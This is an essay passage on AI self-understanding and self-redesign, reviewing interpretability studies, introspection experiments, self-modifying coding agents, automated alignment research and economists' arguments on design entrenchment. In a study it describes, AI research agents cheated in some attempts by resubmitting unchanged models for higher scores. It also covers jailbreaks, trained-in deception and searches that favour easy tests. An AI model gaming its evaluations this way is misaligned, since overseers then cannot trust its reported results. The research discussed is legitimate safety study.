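The method often fails, however. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues give more precise figures for a smaller, 18-layer model:

- The substitute, running without error terms, chose the same next token as the original for 50 percent of prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the easiest cases didn't count.
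- On average, features rather than error terms supplied 80 percent of the input to the important parts of each diagram.
- Counting only chains of influence that ran all the way from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error term, the figure was 61 percent.

None of these figures measures how much of the model people understand. A feature counts as explained even if nobody knows exactly what it represents, and the diagrams don't explain why the attention layers draw on particular parts of the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed that it answered "B" because B was the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. In the diagram for a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term.

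Anthropic has since extended the method to attention, according to the July 2025 entries in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. With its main new methods in 2026, Anthropic instead tries to put the contents of a model's activations into words.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to explain. One learns to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. If *h* is the original activation, *r* the reconstruction and *m* the average activation, the score is

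1 − E[|*h* − *r*|²] / E[|*h* − *m*|²]

where E is an average over many activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

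The descriptions also contain many false claims, and the rate doesn't fall much with training. Given a text about Korean history, for example, a description may name a source that the text never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. To test whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses, the researchers took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", and used the reconstructed activations to steer the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

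These descriptions also cover less than a circuit does. They give some of the information at one layer of the model, but not how the model computed it or will use it.

### The part of a model that it can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for the activations that a model can itself put into words. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a direction in the activations for each word. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that a few of these directions can describe. The "J" stands for the Jacobian, the table of rates of change used in the calculation.

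When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions like this one, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

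The J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activations, and the model does a lot without it. In one experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with various instructions, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
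| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

So the model could use information about the language in two ways, and only one of them depended on the part it reports. An agent with this structure might describe its deliberate reasoning honestly and accurately but leave out most of what it does automatically, as people do when they explain how they ride a bicycle.

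The 10 percent figure doesn't measure how much of its computation a model can report, because a small variation in activations can have a large effect. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss some reportable content.

### Whether bigger models are harder to explain

To find out whether self-explanation has a limit that moves as models grow, researchers would need to measure how many parts need explaining and how many can be explained at several model sizes. The studies above don't allow this comparison because they use different methods, models and amounts of effort.

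Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results for three models give mixed evidence on whether larger minds are harder to explain. Reconstruction was worse for Opus 4.6 than for two smaller models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but the descriptions of Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of how informative they were. The researchers also gave the three models different amounts of training and warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison.

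Larger models may be harder to understand. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that models with more than 70 billion parameters have many more possible combinations of components, may have more superposition, and may spread the work behind each answer over more attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many methods test one possible connection at a time. A model with ten times as many features has about a hundred times as many possible connections, so the work of testing them all grows just as fast, as in the toy model where every part interacts with every other.

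But how hard a model is to understand may depend less on its size than on its design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share part of their calculations, each circuit was mostly in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly broke it. In models of similar size with ordinary attention, the circuits were spread out and harder to disrupt. Engineers adopted grouped-query attention to make models cheaper to run, so the easier-to-study circuits were a side effect. Six models aren't enough to establish a general rule, but the result shows that larger models aren't always harder to understand.

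*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models and narrow tasks. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, their abilities could get further ahead of people's understanding of how they work.

### Building a network to be understood

Legible design means building a system so that its workings can be understood, which often makes it perform somewhat worse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

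The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the model at its average activations.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

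The explanations could also predict mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues found that one model decides how many brackets to use by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model use too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

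Even in these models the parts weren't fully separate. The main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and those of the bracket circuit have 283. A researcher also needed about a day to work out each of the three circuits that the team studied in detail, and the team had chosen those three because they looked simple.

Among models of the same size, sparser ones were easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. To match an ordinary model's performance, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run. Even at 100 times, a training run that takes one month would take more than eight years on the same hardware.

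Gao and colleagues think better training methods and software could reduce this inefficiency, and they found that larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret. But they haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

Another option, which requires less computation, is to use a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a translator between its activations and those of an ordinary model. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had appeared in the text, then translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other mark. They regard the result as preliminary.

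A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models have individually understandable roles, unlike weights in ordinary models. Sparse models therefore support the toy model's conclusion that design can make a mind easier to explain, though so far only in small networks and with a large loss of efficiency.

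### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

If a language model correctly predicts what it would do in some situation, that doesn't show it has special knowledge of itself. It might be using general knowledge of how such models behave, which an outside observer could also have. Researchers therefore test for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't.

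In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether their response to a prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. For comparison, they trained other models on the same facts about each model's behaviour. On simple tasks, models predicted themselves better than the others could, even after the researchers deliberately changed their behaviour. The researchers didn't find this ability on more complex tasks.

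Siyuan Song and colleagues reported negative results on models' self-knowledge in 2025. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it gave the sentences when predicting text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In another study, they asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model can sometimes do this from the text it has just written, but another model can do just as well from the same text.

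The results from 2026 are also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a separate model predict the first model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other families of models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the notes a model writes while working out an answer, which the other models don't have. But Gemma 3 models, which don't write such notes, showed an advantage too.

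By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no sign that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. The models got much better at this, but each was equally good at predicting the other after training on the same examples. Perhaps outsiders can predict a model as well as it predicts itself once they have enough examples of its behaviour.

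Asking models to explain their internal processes may be a better test of self-understanding, since a list of past answers doesn't contain those processes. Without special training, models can be badly wrong about them. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, then combining the results. When they asked it how it had done a sum, it described the method taught in school of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

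*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) shows that training can improve models' explanations of their internal processes. The researchers trained models to describe what their internal features represent and to predict the effects of changing internal activations or removing part of the input. A model explained itself better than other models could explain it, even when the other models were more capable. Models were also better at explaining features in models similar to themselves.

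This suggests that the advantage comes from sharing an internal format, much as notes are easier to read in your own shorthand. If so, an exact copy should have the same advantage.

### Detecting an inserted concept

Another way to test self-knowledge is to change a model's internal state and see whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) does this with activation patterns that represent particular concepts. To get the pattern for text in capitals, for example, he subtracts a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capitals. He then adds this pattern to the model's activations while asking it whether it detects an injected thought.

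Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time when he used the best layer and strength. They could report the concept before writing anything related to it, so they hadn't inferred it from their own text. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail. He also can't verify the other details they give about the experience, which they may have made up.

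In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. The model later described the word as an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to write something, so someone who can edit those activations can mislead it about its own intentions.

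Later studies show that the success rate varies widely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The model detected 242 of them at least 32 percent of the time and the other 258 less often.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier activations of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally reported only 0.3 percent of them, but this rose to 39.9 percent after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, with only a 0.6 percent increase in false alarms. Even when the model denied that anything had happened, the researchers found clear signs of detection in its middle layers, which faded in the last few layers. A model's answers can therefore understate what it detects about itself.

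The model was less good at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted. After the helpful prompt, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry about 3.17 bits.

The J-space may explain some of these failures. When Anthropic's researchers inserted only the part of a concept's pattern that lies in the J-space, the model often reported the concept. The rest of the pattern contains over 90 percent of the variation, but inserting it led to few reports, even at several times the strength.

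This is still far from self-explanation. A model can detect an inserted concept without understanding how it does so, much as a person can hear a loud noise without knowing how the ear works. Zhang and colleagues call this ability in present models "quasi-introspection".

### Using AI systems to interpret models

AI systems now help interpret models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features in circuit diagrams, which used to require a lot of human work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of misbehavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

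Automation makes explanations easier to produce, but someone still has to check them. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability mainly lacks good basic units, and that features or sparse circuits could provide them. An AI system could label a million neurons in a day, but the labels wouldn't be much use if each neuron did ten unrelated things.

None of these experiments tests whether a strong model explains a weaker one better than it explains itself, which would help answer whether limits on self-understanding are permanent. The experiments on privileged access keep the model being explained the same and change the explainer. In some of them, a model explains itself better than a stronger model can. Testing Yampolskiy's idea that a system could lose the ability to understand itself by improving would require keeping the explainer the same and changing the model it explains.

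One experiment could compare how well models explain themselves and each other. Researchers could take a small, a medium and a large model from one family, have each explain all three with the same effort per part, and measure how well the nine sets of explanations predict the effects of changing the explained model's activations. If Yampolskiy is right, the large model should explain the small one best, and the models' explanations of themselves should get worse with size. If understanding keeps up with complexity, these self-explanations should stay as good or improve.

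### What this evidence can show about a superintelligence

Lindsey's results are evidence against the view that a neural network can only imitate human talk about inner states, since its reports sometimes depend on its own inner states. The circuits in sparse models show that training can produce mechanisms people can put into words, though Wolfram could still be right about most of what large networks do.

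Failures are much weaker evidence, because they may come from methods that are only a few years old and that a superintelligence could improve on.

Trends would be more informative, but they can't show where the limit is. Suppose researchers could explain 50 percent of one model, 60 percent of the next and 65 percent of the one after. If the gains kept halving, the share explained would never pass 70 percent, but the same three figures also fit a slow rise to 100 percent.

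A rise in the share of features an agent can explain wouldn't rule out a moving limit either. An agent that can't explain 10 percent of its 100 million features has more left to explain than one that can't explain half of its 1 million. Whether that matters depends on what the unexplained features do, which is hard to find out.

Results from present models may also not apply to systems designed differently. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". No experiment on a small model can rule this out. However, developers have only recently begun to train models to explain themselves, and an agent that wanted to understand itself could make explaining itself a goal from the start.

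## Whether redesign needs understanding

A chess program can improve itself without understanding its own code, by changing the code at random and keeping the versions that win. This is a counterexample to the assumption that an agent can rebuild only what it understands. People who expect a superintelligence to rebuild its own mind usually rely on that assumption and expect it to understand its mind first. People who think it will never fully understand itself often conclude, for the same reason, that it can't fully rebuild itself. But a chess program is small and winning is easy to measure, so the example may not apply to a superintelligence.

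An agent has at least three ways to redesign something it can't explain. It can try changes and keep the ones that test well, build a new system that does the same job as the old one, or start again with a design it can understand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays the same throughout, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. Each round works roughly as follows:

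1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some programming problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The Polyglot gain had looked bigger during the search, from 14 to 38 percent, because the search used only 50 of the problems, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate the best agent.

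The agents made the kinds of changes a programmer might make. They learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped when the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer model, the first agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems and the best one solved 59.5 percent.

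Progress soon slowed when the researchers had the first agent make all the changes, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents. The archive also mattered, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. In Alexander's story, perfectly intense competition eliminates the animals with a third of an eye in the same way.

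However, the agents changed only ordinary Python code, which they could read. The language model's weights, which nobody can fully explain, stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show an agent rebuilding a mind it can't understand. The agents also had no control over the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Later systems relax some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how well an agent and its descendants (its clade) perform, so an agent that is mediocre at coding can still get more chances if its descendants do well. Another successor, Hyperagents, lets the system edit the procedure that modifies agents, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that it produced gains in more than one domain.

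All such systems need some way to tell which changes are improvements. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found that this need is a bottleneck in every branch of the field. Self-training works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and works less well elsewhere. They also mention "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one campaign of experiments to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of method. Such a system can redesign itself without understanding itself any better.

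### Retraining a network without explaining it

Search can also change a network's weights. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

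Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, get a score from a separate program and try again. If a model scored *b* on a test before training and *s* afterwards, where a perfect score is 1, the method had closed this share of the gap:

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A rise from 60 to 80 percent therefore closes half the gap. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 33 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to raise the score on every test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics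 or ability to follow instructions.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Human researchers had suggested methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human suggestion on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

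The agents managed this without a full account of how a model produces a lie. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But the agents used some knowledge of how models work. Many of their methods for jailbreaks edited a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Interpretability researchers had described this direction in 2024. The agents also began with a survey of earlier research. When the researchers removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they compared only one run of each kind. Partial understanding may therefore speed up a search that could succeed without it.

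In another experiment, a weaker model improved a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 on a general index of capability to Sonnet's 156. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. This is some evidence that an agent could correct a successor it can't explain, though a much more capable successor would be harder to correct.

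These methods' main limitation is that they can reduce only behaviours that someone has measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that they may have harmed abilities they didn't test, and they don't know whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if the remaining failures appear only in tasks that last days, because each test would then take days too. Searching for better scores also rewards tricks, and 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

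### The pace of research at Anthropic

AI companies already redesign systems they only partly understand. Anthropic, for example, can explain only a small part of what its models do, but it keeps releasing more capable ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up this work. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

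METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including models from other developers lowers the central estimate to 1.4. METR's rough guess is that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

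Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The acceleration also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. If each company sped up once and by a similar amount, Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training technique later.

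Even if METR is right about the cause, its assessment doesn't show AI improving itself alone. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

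METR also didn't measure how well anyone understood the models. Better understanding might have caused some of the acceleration, so the assessment can't show that understanding is unnecessary. It does count against the stronger claim that progress has to stop until someone can explain the current model.

### Replacing a program without seeing its code

An agent that can't understand one of its parts could build a substitute by copying what it does. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, measures a similar ability. An AI model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The new version has to produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees while working.

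Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest of the 25 programs would take a human engineer weeks to months to rebuild without AI. One of them is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a person would need 2 to 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week is about 6 to 49 times as long.

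Progress has been fast. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026), found that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent when The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported on the new benchmark, although every model still failed the most complex tasks.

The models may have seen some of the original programs during training. Epoch AI doesn't think this explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they apparently had memorised. But Epoch AI can't rule out that memory helped.

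MirrorCode is good evidence that a system can replace something without examining its internal workings. It is weaker evidence about minds, because a program like gotree has a correct output for every input, so a tester can compare the original and its replacement exactly. An agent's conversations and plans have no single correct version to check against, and two good versions of the agent might respond quite differently.

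Second, tests cover only some of what a system does. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a niche command for changing date annotations. This is close to perfect for a bioinformatics tool. If an agent replaced its own judgement with a substitute that matched it in 2,000 of 2,001 situations, how much the difference mattered would depend on the one situation where they diverged. The agent would know about the difference only because it had tested that situation.

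The benchmark also does not measure how easy the new program is to understand. An agent could replace one tangled part with another, for example by training a new network to imitate the old one, and still have no explanation of either.

### Starting again with a legible design

An agent might avoid this problem by designing a new mind from scratch that it can understand. It would need to know how to build a mind, but not how its current one works. Similarly, people learned to build aircraft before they fully understood how birds fly.

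The old mind could still provide tests and training data. The agent could run both versions side by side and investigate whenever their answers differed. It could also move its work to the new version one task at a time, so that a failure would affect only that task.

Nobody has built a legible system that matches a leading AI model. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are easier to explain, but they cost far more to train and run than ordinary models of equal ability. A superintelligence might find a cheaper method. If it didn't, a legible successor would have to compete with rivals that got the same results for a small fraction of the cost.

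Some people doubt that anyone can design a complex system from scratch. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes John Gall's claim in *Systemantics* that complex systems work only if they evolved from simple systems that worked. The commenter admits that Gall's principles are anecdotal and often humorous. The gotree result is a partial counterexample, since a model produced a sizable working toolkit in 14 hours. But that model had an existing program to imitate, and it could build the new one gradually, which is roughly what Gall recommends.

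The principle is more persuasive for abilities that nobody knows how to write down. An agent could probably design a legible calendar from scratch, but it would need a theory of what makes things funny to design a legible sense of humour. It might not have that theory even if its jokes were excellent.

### Hanson's argument from entrenchment

Hanson doubts that redesign will be easy even for very intelligent agents, because a design can become entrenched, meaning that too much else depends on it for anyone to replace it easily. One of his examples is that large organisms are still made of cells, although their bodies have changed enormously since the first multicellular life. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that human minds could last in a similar way, as modestly modified components of much larger minds.

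Several readers objected in the comments, one pointing out that an intelligent designer, unlike evolution, can step back and try another approach. Hanson replied that intelligence helps a designer escape from a mediocre design, but that escaping is still not easy. In Overcoming Bias he adds that entrenchment continues in systems that human-level intelligences manage, and "it will continue even with superintelligence".

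Another critic, whom the page doesn't name, argued that fast growth weakens the comparison with cells. By the time multicellular organisms appeared, evolution had already done a huge amount of work, and the total was growing slowly, so redoing it would have taken a very long time. By contrast, the next hundred years will involve more economic work than all of human history before them. The critic concluded that redoing old work will take fairly little effort, and that putting even a small fraction of current effort into new designs would be enough to catch up with the old ones.

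Hanson thought the critic was assuming that designers would soon be powerful enough to repeat all of biology's work, including the organisation of the brain. He expected much less in the near future. He also raised a coordination problem. A whole economy might do better with a new design, but each small part does better by matching the standard everyone else uses. He preferred to measure time in doublings of the world economy instead of years.

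That choice of unit accounts for some of the disagreement. If an economy grows at a steady rate, it produces as much in each doubling as in all its earlier history. Redoing all past work would therefore take the whole output of the next doubling, but only a seventh of the output of the next three doublings and about a thousandth of the output of the next ten. So the critic can be right about the next century even if Hanson is right about the next doubling or two. Hanson accepts that old designs may lose influence in the very long run, but doubts that anyone can say much about what happens that far ahead.

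Growth also helps only with work that doesn't grow along with the economy. Suppose a part takes 100 hours to redesign, and each of the 100 other things that depend on it takes an hour to adapt, for a total of 200 hours. If the economy becomes a thousand times bigger and the number of dependent things grows just as much, the total is 100,100 hours. The redesign's share of the economy's work has fallen only by half, and further growth will hardly reduce it. The critic's argument is strong when most of the work is redoing the old design, but much weaker when most of it is adapting the things that depend on that design.

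Adapters can reduce that second burden. One commenter notes that mathematicians can often interpret one system of axioms inside another, so that every result in the first carries over to the second without extra work. Physical systems always have some overhead where their parts connect. Software falls in between, since a fast computer can imitate an old one well enough to run its programs.

Another reader asked whether entrenchment matters much in a modular system, since the whole can adapt even when many of its parts are too interconnected to be worth changing. The reply was that people have less reason to replace an adaptable system, so it lasts longer. Both points can be true. Unix is more than 50 years old and runs on phones its designers didn't foresee, and that adaptability is a large part of why nobody has had to replace it.

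In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson also describes how software rots. As people keep adapting it to new conditions, it tends to become more fragile and harder to change, until starting again is often less work. Rot gives an agent a reason to replace an old design, even though entrenchment makes that difficult.

An agent that relied on search for many generations might find each improvement harder to get than the last, because the search itself may make the agent more complex. The automated researchers' methods became more complex during each run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues similarly warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex internal logic that people can't interpret.

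### Which parts a search can safely change

How well a search works depends on how many other things each change affects. Suppose a change improves its target but also affects *k* other abilities, and has a 10 percent chance of damaging each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it does no damage is 0.9ᵏ:

| Other abilities affected | Chance of no damage | Average number of attempts needed |
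|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 38,000 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 new agents. At that rate, 38,000 attempts would take about 18 years. The probabilities behind the 38,000 figure are invented, but they show why a method that works well on loosely connected parts can be far too slow on tightly connected ones.

A coding agent's file editor is loosely connected to the rest of the agent, which sends it a request and gets a result, so a better editor is unlikely to make the agent worse at arithmetic. If a change breaks the editor, the agent fails its next test, and an older version is still in the archive.

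The behaviours of a trained network are more connected. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that reducing one alignment failure can worsen another. For example, training a model to behave consistently can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, it therefore had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. Sonnet 5 still found a good solution after about 50 attempts, so the connections weren't strong enough to prevent this.

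One reason is that training calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would improve the score, and then adjusts billions of weights together. The table applies to random changes, and training can find combinations that random changes would almost never hit. But it protects only the abilities that affect the score. If a change damages something that nobody measures, more efficient training will do the damage sooner.

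The most connected part of a language model may be the internal format that its layers share. Later layers depend on the activations from earlier layers keeping their meanings. Changing what an activation represents would be like changing a word of the genetic code, because everything that reads it would have to change too. An agent that understood the format could rewrite every layer to match, and one that didn't could still train a new model with a different format and test whether it did the same job. Entrenchment inside a mind therefore mainly hinders changing it piece by piece. Replacing the whole mind avoids this problem, but the replacement still has to satisfy the people, programs and other agents that rely on the original's present behaviour.

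The test is the hardest part to change by search. An agent can compare two file editors by counting the problems it solves with each. To judge whether a new test is better, it needs some other standard, and a search that rewards high scores will favour tests that are easy to pass. Chen, Wang and Qu found very few systems that rewrite their own standard of improvement without human review. An agent that did this would need to know which of its purposes the old test served, and it can't learn that from test scores.

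## What each answer implies for selection slack

An agent that can improve itself by trial and error can also lose traits that way. If its love of music uses computing time without raising its test scores, a search for higher scores may eliminate that love, even if the agent can't explain where it comes from. Selection slack therefore depends both on how well agents understand themselves and on how strongly competition pushes them to shed such traits.

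### Outsourced minds and joyless work

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two futures in which technology keeps advancing while everything people care about disappears. He doesn't predict either, but thinks nobody has strong grounds for ruling them out.

One of these futures starts with uploads, which are digital copies of human brains. Researchers learn to divide an upload's mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload might begin by renting arithmetic from a specialist firm, then pay another firm to put its thoughts into words, and finally hire an executive module to run its life. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a very rich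 economy with no conscious beings in it.

In the other future, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, sport and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not help future minds. The most successful worker might spend all its time on dull, repetitive tasks that raise output by a tiny fraction.

Competition among uploads could be very harsh because they can copy themselves almost instantly. Bostrom suggests that their population could double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the computers they run on. People today have more slack partly because they have far fewer children than they could support, which Bostrom regards as a temporary mismatch between their evolved desires and modern conditions.

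The outsourcing scenario depends on whether modules from different minds can work together. Bostrom concedes that an arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module. Standardization might then be "almost completely unworkable", and the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since human-like minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. If the modules do depend heavily on each other, they will be hard to explain as well as to replace.

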